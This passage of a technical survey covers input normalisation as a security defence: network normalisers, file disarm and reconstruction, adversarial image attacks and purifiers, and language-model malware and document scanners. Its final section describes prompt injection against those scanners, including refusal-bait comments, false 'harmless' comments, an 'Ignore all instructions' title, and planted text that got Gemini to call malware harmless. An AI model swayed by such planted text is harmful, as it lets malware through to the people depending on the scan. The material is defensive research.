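They concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a connection of 100 megabits per second in each direction. Hostile fragments reduce output to about a twentieth of the normal rate, and the normaliser would then have to start discarding fragments. Computers and networks have become much faster since 2001, so the ratios are more informative today than the absolute speeds.

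Some changes also interfere with legitimate uses of the network. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many more routers it may pass through. An attacker can set the counter so that a packet reaches the monitor but expires before it reaches the computer. Norm raises low counters to prevent this, but doing so breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that relies on packets expiring at each router in turn. Raising the counter could also let a packet caught in a routing loop through the normaliser circulate forever. Norm also clears a flag that forbids fragmentation, which disrupts the method computers use to find the largest packet size a route can carry. Handley and colleagues let each site decide which of these changes are worth making.

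They also couldn't remove one ambiguity. A sender can mark a byte as urgent, and some applications receive that byte separately from the rest of the text. If the "b" in "robot" is urgent, one application reads "robot" and another reads "root". Both readings are legitimate, and the monitor can't tell from the packets which one applies. But the applications they knew of kept to one behaviour for a whole connection, so the monitor only has to follow two readings.

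Governments go further at the boundaries of classified networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a "protocol break" at each network layer in systems that connect secret networks to others. In a protocol break, the gateway ends the incoming connection and opens a new one. It passes on the content but none of the sender's packets, so there is no odd packet structure left to correct.

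### Content disarm and reconstruction

Normalisers and protocol breaks leave files unchanged, so a malicious PDF passes through them intact. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) applies the same idea to files. The software reads a document, builds a new one from the permitted parts, and delivers only the new one.

Images are the simplest case. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) presents ImSan, a tool for images that are also valid files of another type, such as a picture with an archive attached. ImSan opens the image with an ordinary image library and writes only the picture, without its metadata, to a new file. This leaves out any content before or after the picture or inside its comments. ImSan doesn't need to detect the hidden file to remove it.

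The researchers confirmed this by inspecting a small selection of the 21 formats that the library can both read and write. They left testing commercial CDR products, and ways to bypass them, to future work. Independent tests of these products are hard to find, so there is little basis for judging how often they fail.

The available official guidance gives rules but no measurements. *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the security manual that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, publishes for government bodies, distinguishes conversion, which changes a file to another format, from sanitisation, which keeps the format and removes or alters risky parts, such as scripts in a PDF. The manual describes sanitisation as less secure and recommends it where conversion isn't appropriate. Sanitisation is probably less secure because a sanitiser keeps anything it doesn't recognise as risky,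 while a converter carries over only what it can parse.

The manual gives four examples of conversion. The losses in the table follow from the formats themselves.

| Conversion | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|
| Word document to PDF | Macros and easy editing |
| PowerPoint slides to JPEG images | Animations, links and selectable text |
| Excel spreadsheet to a CSV table | Formulas, charts and formatting |
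| PDF to plain text | Pictures and page layout |

Most of the people who lose these features are recipients of harmless files, because a gateway converts everything. About 2% of the PDFs that Carmony and colleagues collected contained scripts but didn't count as malware, so removing all scripts would have altered these files without an obvious security reason. Some of the scripts may have done nothing important, and some of the files may have been malware that few scanners recognised. Conversion to plain text would have changed every PDF in the collection.

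According to GCSB, conversion often removes malicious content or disrupts it enough to make it ineffective. Conversion doesn't help with some formats, such as XML. The gateway also has to convert files inside other files, which includes unpacking archives and converting their contents. The manual advises agencies to block anything they can't inspect. GootLoader's malformed archives would then either fail to open at the gateway and be blocked, or reach the user repacked in a form that every unarchiver reads the same way.

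### What the rewriter still has to get right

The rewriter can parse a hostile file incorrectly, as long as the file cannot take control of the rewriter. That is a risk because the rewriter runs a complex parser on input that attackers have designed, and such parsers can have security flaws, as ClamAV's unpacking code did. Some formats are riskier than others. An EPS file, one of the image formats on ImSan's list, is a program that software has to run to draw the picture. An attacker can also send an archive that expands until the gateway runs out of memory or disk space. The New Zealand manual recommends limiting these resources and blocking any file that exceeds the limits.

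The detector also has to examine the rewriter's output. If it examines only the original, the rewriter may misread a file and produce harmful content that the detector never examined. Handley and colleagues met a similar problem with outgoing traffic. Their monitor sits on the internal network's side of the normaliser, so it reads packets from internal computers before the normaliser cleans them. An internal computer attacking someone outside can therefore still use ambiguous packets to evade the monitor. They suggest adding a second normaliser on the other side of the monitor, or building the monitor into the normaliser.

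Delivering the output to applications closes the gap only if they all read it the same way, which is much harder to ensure for office documents than for the invented format. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Penghui Li (2026) describes a budget spreadsheet that stores a total as 1,000,000 with a standard number format that shows amounts in thousands. A person viewing it in Excel sees $1,000, but a program that extracts the stored value gets 1,000,000. One of the two other display programs Li used misread the format.

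A sanitiser that rebuilds this spreadsheet as a spreadsheet will probably keep the number format, since many accountants use it legitimately. Li expects content sanitisers to miss the file because it is valid and contains no malicious code. Converting the file to CSV would solve the problem, because a CSV file stores the same characters that it displays. The converter might output the wrong total, but everyone would see the same one.

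Rebuilding a file does not remove harm that lies in its permitted content. In the invented format, a file with n = 4, k = 0 and the content 9, 9, 8, 10 is already in standard form, so the rewriter delivers it unchanged and only the detector can stop it. A fraudster's bank details on an invoice and a sentence that persuades the reader to visit a malicious website both survive conversion from Word to PDF. If an organisation permits macros because its staff need them, malicious macros can also pass. CDR therefore works best against attacks that exploit a file's structure or run code hidden in it, and the detector still has to catch the rest.

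### Signed programs and files that must not change

Some cleaning steps for PE files rewrite the program, which normally invalidates the signature of a signed file. This does no harm when the defender cleans only a copy, because the user still receives the signed original. If the user receives the cleaned version instead, Windows can no longer confirm who published the program. The gateway could sign the cleaned version with its own key, but that signature would only prove that the file came through the gateway.

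Signed contracts have the same problem. A gateway can verify the signature before rewriting the document and record the result, but the recipient can't repeat the check, and a court may want to repeat it. Rewriting can also cause problems when a document passes through two gateways. The New Zealand manual advises agencies to verify the integrity of content where applicable and to block files that fail. If the first gateway sanitises a signed document but leaves the old signature in it, a second gateway that follows this advice will block the document.

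Some unsigned files also have to stay identical. Software downloads often come with a published hash, a short value computed from the file, so that users can check they have the right version. Changing a single byte changes the hash. Investigators need unaltered copies of digital evidence, and a backup is of little use if it differs from the original. The gateway can't rebuild an encrypted file without the key.

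Programs would be difficult to rebuild even without signatures. A rewriter could arrange the headers and sections in a layout that every version of Windows loads identically, which would remove the differences that Nisi and colleagues found, but this might break installers that read their own overlay. The rewriter also couldn't remove the active content, because that is most of the program. The New Zealand manual therefore requires agencies to block all executable files from entering classified networks, and recommends the same for other gateways. This works for an office whose administrators install software from a separate, trusted source. People who download their own programs need the unaltered file, so their scanner has to classify the original and handle the differences between its parser and the Windows loader.

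## Images: cleaning transformations and the resizing step

A malware scanner can try to match how the Windows loader reads a file, but an image classifier usually has no such program to match, because the other reader of a picture is a person. As a defence, developers clean images to erase small changes that an attacker may have made. They also resize images because many classifiers accept only one size, but shrinking an image can make what the model receives differ from what the person sees.

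### What a person uses in a picture

An adversarial image looks normal to a person but gets the wrong label from the model. For example, noise too faint for people to notice may cause a car's software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The correct label depends on human perception, which *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes as hard to model or test.

Researchers therefore limit how much an image may change, as a substitute for requiring that it look the same. The most common limit applies separately to each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255. A limit of 8 means no value may change by more than 8. Other limits cap the number of altered pixels or the overall size of the change.

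This leaves A(x), the part of the input that the application uses, without an exact definition. The substitute doesn't make the no-influence condition workable either. Suppose preprocessing had to give the same output for any two images within the limit of 8. A black image can become a white one in 32 steps of at most 8. Each step would have to leave the output unchanged, so the black and white images would get the same output. The same argument applies to any two images, so the only normaliser that meets the condition is the constant one, which Wang and colleagues called perfectly robust but useless.

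Every useful transformation produces different outputs for some images that look alike, and an attacker can search for such images. A cleaner for Windows programs has an advantage because it can delete an overlay completely.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues argued that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. Their method, feature squeezing, removes some of it by reducing the colour depth or smoothing the image.

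Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With one bit per pixel, every pixel becomes either black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting a pixel by up to 0.3 does not change its rounded value if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. The filter therefore suits images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. Against one strong attack, it raised the share of digits labelled correctly from 0% to 100%.

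The main smoothing method was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. It works well against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, because an isolated dot rarely becomes the median.

The table gives averages over nine to eleven attacks, each run on 100 images. None of the attacks accounted for squeezing. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 tiny colour photos and ImageNet larger photos.

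| Images | Squeezing | Attacked images labelled correctly | Unaltered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 13.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 1-bit colour | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit colour | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | median filter | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet | none | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet | 4-bit colour | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | median filter | 68.1% | 65.4% |

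Xu and colleagues didn't recommend relying on a single squeezer as a defence. For example, an attacker who knows about the one-bit filter can build an image entirely from the values 0.49 and 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the filter turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose, so the cleaning step itself produces the harmful input.

"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" uses squeezing to detect attacks rather than to clean images. The detector runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image, then adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives two classes 90% and 10% before squeezing, and 20% and 80% after it, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would reject this image. A detector that took the highest score from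 several squeezers caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It also rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of unaltered images, respectively.

The detector did worst against the simplest attack, which takes a single large step. It caught only 21% of those images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that the squeezers cope only with small changes. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) similarly reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

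*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an adaptive attack that searches for images that get the same wrong label before and after squeezing, so the detector finds no disagreement. The attack originally succeeded every time. When Xu and colleagues ran it against their own MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold, it succeeded 68% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. Many of the resulting images were badly distorted, and the success rate was 1% when changes were capped at 0.3.

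That low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack couldn't calculate how to get past the colour rounding. It restarted from random points and relied on luck. Xu and colleagues also tried choosing the cutoff between black and white at random, which reduced the uncapped success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack designed for three possible cutoffs at once raised it back to about 47%.

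### Transformations that block gradients

Most image attacks, like several of those on MalConv, rely on the model's gradient. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues therefore looked for transformations that were random and had no usable gradient. They argued that a median filter is a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

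They tested cropping and rescaling, 3-bit colour, JPEG compression and two more elaborate transformations:

- Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and computes the simplest image that fits them.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. It takes each patch from a collection of a million clean ones, choosing one that resembles the original patch.

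Quilting is the closest of these to a normaliser, since every pixel in the result comes from a clean image. But the attacker's pixels determine which patches the software chooses, so they can still influence the label.

Guo and colleagues used ImageNet and a classifier that labelled 76% of unaltered photos correctly. In one test, the attacker knew the classifier but not the transformation. Averaging the predictions for 30 random crops gave the correct label for 40% to 60% of attacked images, and the two elaborate methods did so for 30% to 40%. Training the classifier on transformed images helped considerably, and quilting then withstood 80% to 90% of attacks designed for a different model. Accuracy on unaltered photos fell to between 65% and 70% for the three best transformations.

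The attacker did not know the transformation in any of these tests. Guo and colleagues expected their best defences to hold up even against an attacker who did, because those defences are randomised and non-differentiable.

### Approximating the missing gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact gradient. Suppose preprocessing rounds colour values to multiples of 16, and the classifier misclassifies the image once a rounded value reaches 112. If the original value is 100, a small change leaves the rounded value at 96, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the value.

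Athalye and colleagues use the real rounding to get the model's output, but compute the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The classifier's gradient then points towards higher values, and five steps of 1 raise the value from 100 to 105, which rounds to 112.

The defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is the cleaning step. A useful g leaves the picture almost the same, so g(x) ≈ x and its slope is roughly 1. The attack therefore uses the gradient of f at g(x) as its estimate of the full gradient, which is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps. The defender can't easily avoid keeping g(x) close to x, because a cleaning step that changed the picture a lot would also spoil unaltered images.

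For random transformations, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that works for nearly all of them. The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's developers reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best transformation from Guo and colleagues | over 60% | 0% |
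| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (each colour value becomes a row of yes-or-no entries) | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model moves the image towards a more probable one) | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and it succeeded even when they required the wrong label in all ten runs. They acknowledge that image quilting may be a stronger defence if the attacker doesn't know its exact details.

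These four were part of a larger pattern. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obstructing gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

One sign of the problem, they suggest, is that a better-informed attack does worse than a less informed one, as in Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's test of rounded malware features. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training also showed this sign, with a reported accuracy of 80% against a fully informed attack but only 67% against images designed for another model. Under the new attack, the encoded model's accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

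Smoothing traffic-sign images had a similar outcome. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) found that smoothing neutralised three common attacks, including ones that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. They also designed an attack that accounts for the filter, and reported that it caused wrong labels without visible noise. Stronger smoothing does not solve the problem, because accuracy began to fall once the filter averaged more than 32 neighbouring pixels.

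### Denoisers that attackers can mislead

Some defenders train a neural network to remove the attacker's noise, which gives the attacker a second network to mislead. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed existing denoisers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. When the attack targeted the denoiser and classifier together, the combination could be much less accurate than the classifier alone.

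In one measurement by Zhou and colleagues, the attacked images were an average distance of 7.5 from the originals, while the denoiser's outputs were 18.7 away. The attack had caused the denoiser to add more distortion than it removed, partly because the developers had trained the denoisers on attacks against the classifier alone. Retraining them on attacks against the whole system helped but didn't fully solve the problem, so Zhou and colleagues also trained the denoiser to resist manipulation.

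### Purification with generative models

Newer defences use image-generating models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a natural picture in many small steps. To purify an image, the defence adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then runs the model to remove the noise. The best-known defence of this type is DiffPure. A related method uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image is, and makes the image more natural over as many as 1,500 steps.

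These defences are hard to test because computing the gradient normally requires keeping every intermediate step in memory, so researchers used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the intermediate images and recalculate each step when needed. This roughly doubles the computing time, but the gradients are exact and the memory required no longer grows with the number of steps.

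The table shows accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8 per colour value, and on ImageNet it was 4.

| Purifier | Images | Earlier estimate | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Another diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | 54.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure, with a standard classifier | ImageNet | 40.9% | 22% |
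| DiffPure, with a wider classifier | ImageNet | 44.4% | 34% |

Du and colleagues used only 510 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, so the ImageNet figures could easily be off by several points. However, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports their main finding for DiffPure. It concludes that earlier work overestimated what diffusion adds, and cites another estimate of 45.83%.

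Earlier defences were defeated by treating the preprocessing step as if it left the image unchanged, but this approximation fails against diffusion purification. When Du and colleagues used it against DiffPure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 86%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation is poor because a diffusion model changes a clean image substantially even when there is nothing to remove, whereas JPEG compression and simple smoothing barely alter it. The same analysis found that purification rarely restores the original image and instead mostly suppresses or redirects the attacker's changes.

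Randomness makes the results hard to compare, because the same image can be labelled correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues repeated the attack but averaged over 50 purifications of each final image, and measured 61.57%. They warn that stopping at the first wrong label exaggerates an attack's success. If an image gets a wrong label in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

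The right measure depends on how people use the system. Averaging makes sense if the system purifies each image many times. If a website purifies each upload once but allows unlimited attempts, an attacker needs only one run to succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives a worst-case estimate of 14.1% for a weaker diffusion defence with nine steps. That test started with only 64 images, and a successful attack took two high-end graphics processors two days.

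How well a purifier works also depends on the images it was trained on. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 7.7% with a diffusion model trained on photos of food and 37.9% with one trained on CINIC-10, a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An organisation with unusual images, such as X-rays, would probably need to train its own purifier.

DiffPure's 42.8% is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training in 2018, under nearly the same limit. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and test images differ. Purification has the practical advantage of not requiring the classifier to be retrained, and with averaging it kept accuracy on unaltered images at 93%. But an attacker who can compute the full gradient still succeeds more than half the time.

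Even these figures assume that the attacker respects the limit on each colour value. The DiffBreak attack instead makes broad, gradual changes that resemble natural variation, guided by a measure of how similar two images look to people. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers. The purifier proposed in *TARO* was substantially more robust, but its developers ran that test themselves. The limit of 8 is only a substitute for human perception, so good results under it don't guarantee protection against other changes that people overlook.

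### What the resizing step leaves out

Resizing can make what the model receives differ much more from what a person sees. Suppose a classifier accepts images of 200 by 200 pixels and the photo is 800 by 800. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, divides the photo into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and keeps one pixel from each. The model therefore receives only 40,000 of the original 640,000 pixels, or 6.25%.

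The remaining 600,000 pixels are missed content, because the person sees them but the model never receives them. If an attacker replaces the 40,000 sampled pixels with another picture, the model receives that whole picture, while the person still sees the original photo with fine dots that may be hard to notice. Xiao and colleagues described attacks on this step in 2019, and Quiring and colleagues studied defences against them in 2020.

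A resizing attack can work even when the classifier makes no mistake. If the small image shows a cat, "cat" is the right label for it. Adversarial training therefore can't help, and neither can a purifier that runs after resizing, since the small image may be a natural picture. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but nothing about the classifier.

The gap depends on how much the image shrinks. If software shrinks a photo to 200 by 200 pixels by picking one original pixel for each new one, it keeps 0.25% of the pixels in a 4,000 by 4,000 photo and 25% of those in a 400 by 400 photo. Some software blends the four nearest pixels instead, but this still uses at most a quarter of the pixels in an 800 by 800 photo.

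### Using every pixel

A resizing method that averages each whole block makes this attack much harder. Suppose all 16 pixels in one block of the 800 by 800 photo have the value 200, and the attacker lowers the sampled pixel to 40. The average is then (15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190. The table shows the resulting value for three methods, and how many pixels the attacker would have to change to lower that value to 40.

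| Method | Result after changing one pixel | Pixels to change for a result of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 40 | 1 |
| Average of the block | 190 | at least 13 |
| Median of the block | 200 | at least 9 |

An attacker who knows the system uses the average or median has to alter more than half of the block. Doing this throughout the photo would defeat the purpose of the attack, because the person would see the second picture too.

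Such an attacker can still use small perturbations. Lowering all 16 pixels by 8 lowers the average by 8, and the gradient through an average is easy to compute exactly. Averaging therefore fixes the problem that resizing caused, but the classifier remains as vulnerable to ordinary adversarial images as before. Developers who switch methods should also retrain or at least retest the classifier, because the new method produces slightly different images from those the classifier was trained on.

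### Showing people what the model receives

Systems that accept images along with text have the same weakness if they shrink uploads carelessly. A large image can contain writing that is unreadable at full size but legible in the smaller copy the model receives, and the model may treat that writing as part of the user's request.

A mail gateway can deliver a rebuilt document in place of the original, and the same approach works for images. If the system shows the user the resized image before the model acts on it, the user and the model receive the same pixels. The system can also refuse oversized images so that it never has to shrink them.

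A preview only helps if somebody looks at it, so a service that sorts millions of uploads automatically has to rely on averaging or on size limits. The defender can choose the model's resizing method but can't control how other people view the original. A phone may shrink the 800 by 800 photo by a different method, while someone who enlarges it on a monitor may notice the dots.

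## Language models that read code and documents

Security companies now use large language models to explain what scripts and text extracted from programs do, and to judge whether the code is malicious. Office workers use the same kind of model to summarise documents. In both cases, the model may read text that the application ignores, or miss text that a person can see. Language models are also vulnerable in a new way, because they receive their instructions and the file's contents as one stream of text, so a sentence in the file can influence them as if it were an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection.

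### Comments that only the model reads

Programmers write comments to explain their code to other people. The interpreter skips them when it runs a script, so an attacker can write anything in them without changing what the script does. This makes comments ignored content, like the overlay of a Windows program.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs further malware. One of its comments contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon, which language models normally refuse. ESET believes the attackers wanted a scanner's model to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code, but doesn't report any scanner that the comment stopped.

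A refusal only helps the attacker if the detector treats it as a clean result. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, and never to let a single model decide whether code is safe. A detector should treat archives it can't open similarly. Refusals are probably easier to act on than unopenable archives, because few harmless scripts would provoke one. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* (2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik says some older layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than solving every problem with complex models.

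Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed such techniques for the security company Cisco Talos. He found 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four malware families. The earliest family has a comment that falsely describes the script as harmless. Over the following 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks.

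The best techniques produced the attacker's intended result in about 35% of test runs. That is unreliable, but adding a comment takes almost no effort. The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is, because Talos searched specifically for such text. Fetterman argues that a defender can always detect the text because it always has to be readable. That is true of blunt instructions, but a false description can look like ordinary documentation.

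Senders of phishing emails exploit the same gap. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails that contain long harmless passages, in one case a whole romance novel, in a font too small for people to see. The security company Sublime Security saw a few dozen cases in one week but none that worked. Like the harmless content that attackers append to Windows programs, these passages contain no instructions and only dilute the evidence.

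### Shrinking a package before the model reads it

For scripts, a defender can delete the comments. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a preprocessor for JavaScript packages from npm, a public registry where developers share code. All four researchers list Socket, a company that sells package scanning, as an affiliation, and one also lists a university.

The researchers' main concern is that a model will miss content. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window limits how many it can process at once. Attackers can exceed this limit by disguising their code in ways that make it longer. A one-line program that prints "Hello World!" grew from 6 tokens to 790 when the researchers ran it through a common disguising tool. In June 2026, attackers hid malicious code in a package with over 100,000 weekly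 downloads by writing the code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. Detectors often skip files of that size.

CASHEWS processes a file in four steps:

1. Decoding reverses common disguises, such as encoded strings. One layer can conceal another, so the software repeats the step until it finds nothing more to decode. It runs small parts of the script in an isolated environment when it can't recover a string otherwise.
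2. Extraction splits the file into units. Developers often bundle dozens of libraries into one file, and most bundling tools leave markers that show where each library begins. This step also extracts strings that contain JavaScript code.
3. Slicing looks for operations that malware commonly needs, such as sending data or starting another program. It then works backwards and keeps only the code that could affect them, along with anything the file makes available to other programs.
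4. Abbreviation replaces long names with short ones and cuts the middle out of long strings and lists.

Suppose a script has one function that formats dates, one that reads a password file and one that sends the password to a server. Sending data is on the list of suspicious operations. The password function supplies what the script sends, so slicing keeps it. Slicing can delete the date function if the sending doesn't depend on that function.

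Decoding undoes some equivalent rewriting, while slicing and abbreviation remove content that attackers add to mislead the model or fill its context window. But a misleading sentence in a short string survives all four steps, because abbreviation applies only above a set length. Removing comments can also discard content that the program uses, because a JavaScript function can read its own source text, including the comments. This is much rarer than an installer reading its overlay, but it breaks the no-loss condition in the same way.

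The preprocessor also needs limits on its own work, since attackers control its input. It decodes for at most 20 rounds and sends at most eight requests per file to the isolated environment, each limited to ten seconds. It doesn't slice a file with more than 256 units, or one whose syntax tree (the parsed structure of the code) has more than 750,000 nodes. When a step reaches a limit, CASHEWS leaves the affected code as it was and continues. An attacker can therefore use up the time allowed for a file but can't block the scanner indefinitely.

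### Better coverage, but not always a lower bill

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected 4,884 package files, half of them malicious, and focused on the 512 that exceeded 25,000 tokens. They tested three language models in two kinds of detector, one that uses a single prompt to get a verdict and one that uses three stages of prompts. If the preprocessed file was still too large, a fallback sent only the three units with the most suspicious operations and sensitive data sources. The table shows the combinations with the largest and smallest improvements in detection. Files that the detector couldn't analyse count as harmless.

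| Detector | Input | Malware missed | Files analysed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | original | 34.3% | 69.7% | $4.67 |
| | preprocessed | 24.1% | 78.5% | $4.34 |
| | preprocessed, with fallback | 15.7% | 100% | $9.34 |
| Three stages, GPT-5.6 Luna | original | 28.3% | 85.7% | $50.37 |
| | preprocessed | 22.3% | 92.0% | $44.05 |
| | preprocessed, with fallback | 20.5% | 99.4% | $51.46 |

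Most of the gain seems to come from files that didn't fit before preprocessing. On the same inputs, the single-prompt detectors caught 27 malicious files after preprocessing that they had missed before, but missed 18 that they had caught. For the three-stage detectors, the figures were 16 and 13.

The paper's net cost saving of 34.6% is a modelled figure for input tokens, minus the cost of preprocessing. On files that a detector could analyse in every version, the token bill fell by 14% to 29%. The fallback, which gives the best detection, doubled the total bill for the first detector in the table, but that is still a reasonable price for scanning files the detector would otherwise skip. Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds per large file.

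The results don't support preprocessing every file. On the full collection, which is mostly small files, the three-stage detector with GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of malware without CASHEWS and 13.1% with CASHEWS and the fallback. A scanner could avoid most of this increase by preprocessing only large files, which the researchers designed CASHEWS to handle.

### Code that the preprocessor may discard

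Slicing depends on a list of suspicious operations. An attacker who knows the list could write malware that uses none of them and put it beside harmless code that uses some. The slicer would then keep the harmless code and might delete the malware. To reduce this risk, CASHEWS keeps the original code in doubtful cases, such as when it finds no suspicious operations or when the script runs code generated at runtime. Because of these checks and the size limits, slicing changed only 27% of the large files.

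Abbreviation is cruder than slicing, but it reduced the typical large file it changed by 19%, compared with 0.6% for slicing. It removes the middle of long encoded strings, which usually doesn't matter because code that decodes and runs such a string already looks suspicious. In one package, cutting out the encoded text raised the model's malware score from 0.3 to 0.9. But an attacker can put malicious code in the middle of a long string with harmless text at both ends, and abbreviation may then delete the only evidence.

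The fallback can also omit the malicious unit. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found malware whose malicious unit ranked fourth when the detector sent only the top three. They discuss attacks designed against CASHEWS but don't measure how often such attacks would succeed, so the detection rates apply to malware whose makers probably didn't know about the tool.

### When the detector cannot delete the text

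The compiler discards a Windows program's comments, but the program still contains plenty of text. A detector built on a language model usually receives a summary of the program, including its imports, sections and readable strings. The program may need those strings to display a message, find a file or contact a server. They are also some of the best evidence about what it does, so a preprocessor can't delete them all the way it strips unused bytes.

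*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a section of non-executing text to malicious programs. The text falsely identifies the program as legitimate software and gives innocent explanations for its suspicious features, but contains no instructions to the model. The program behaves as before, and all the original evidence remains visible. A version with explicit instructions failed on all 35 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had initially labelled malicious, while the false story led the model to label 30 of them harmless.

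| Model | Labelled harmless | Not labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 43% |

The last column, which also counts "suspicious" and "unknown" verdicts, overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already labelled nine of them "suspicious" before the attack. The attack therefore downgraded at most 16 programs, or 46%. A downgrade still matters, because analysts often start with the files labelled malicious. The attack was less effective on Linux malware, where the story fitted the programs' real features less well. Gemini labelled 16 of 40 such programs harmless, and the other two models labelled none of them harmless.

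The proposed defence is to separate claims from verified facts. A company's name in a program is only a claim that the program comes from that company. The software that prepares the summary can check the digital signature and tell the model whether it confirms the claim, contradicts it or is missing, so the model doesn't have to assess whether the text is true. Ideally, an unverified claim could raise suspicion but never lower it, as in a monotonic detector, although a language model can't guarantee this.

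Choi and colleagues tested only a weaker version, a prompt that told Gemini to treat text and metadata in the file as unverified claims. Gemini labelled 15 of the 35 programs harmless with the prompt, down from 29 without it (a figure that differs by one from the earlier run). The prompt therefore helps but isn't enough. The test included no harmless programs, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Small developers often don't sign their software, and a detector that discounts every unverified description might flag much of it.

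### What a person sees and what the extractor reads

An attacker who alters an office document may be trying to make the model answer questions about its content incorrectly, rather than to change a malware verdict. Most systems give the model text that a program called an extractor has pulled from the file, instead of the page as a reader sees it. Li's spreadsheet, which displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000, misleads the model because most extractors return the stored number.

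To find such disagreements systematically, Li analysed the source code of three extraction libraries to list the parts of a document they could read. His method found 179 types of element that the PowerPoint library could read, while an ordinary code search found only 2. He then built test documents with a different marker word in each place that can hold text, such as footers, speaker notes and hidden rows. He ran ten widely used extractors on these documents and compared the markers in their output with those that Word, Excel or PowerPoint shows by default.

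The comparison found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from the text on screen. In 19, an extractor read text that a person doesn't see, and in the other 12, it dropped visible text. Extractors can also change the meaning of visible text. PowerPoint files don't specify a reading order for text boxes, and four of the five PowerPoint extractors put the boxes of a test slide in the wrong order. In a contract, the wrong order can reverse which party owes an obligation to the other.

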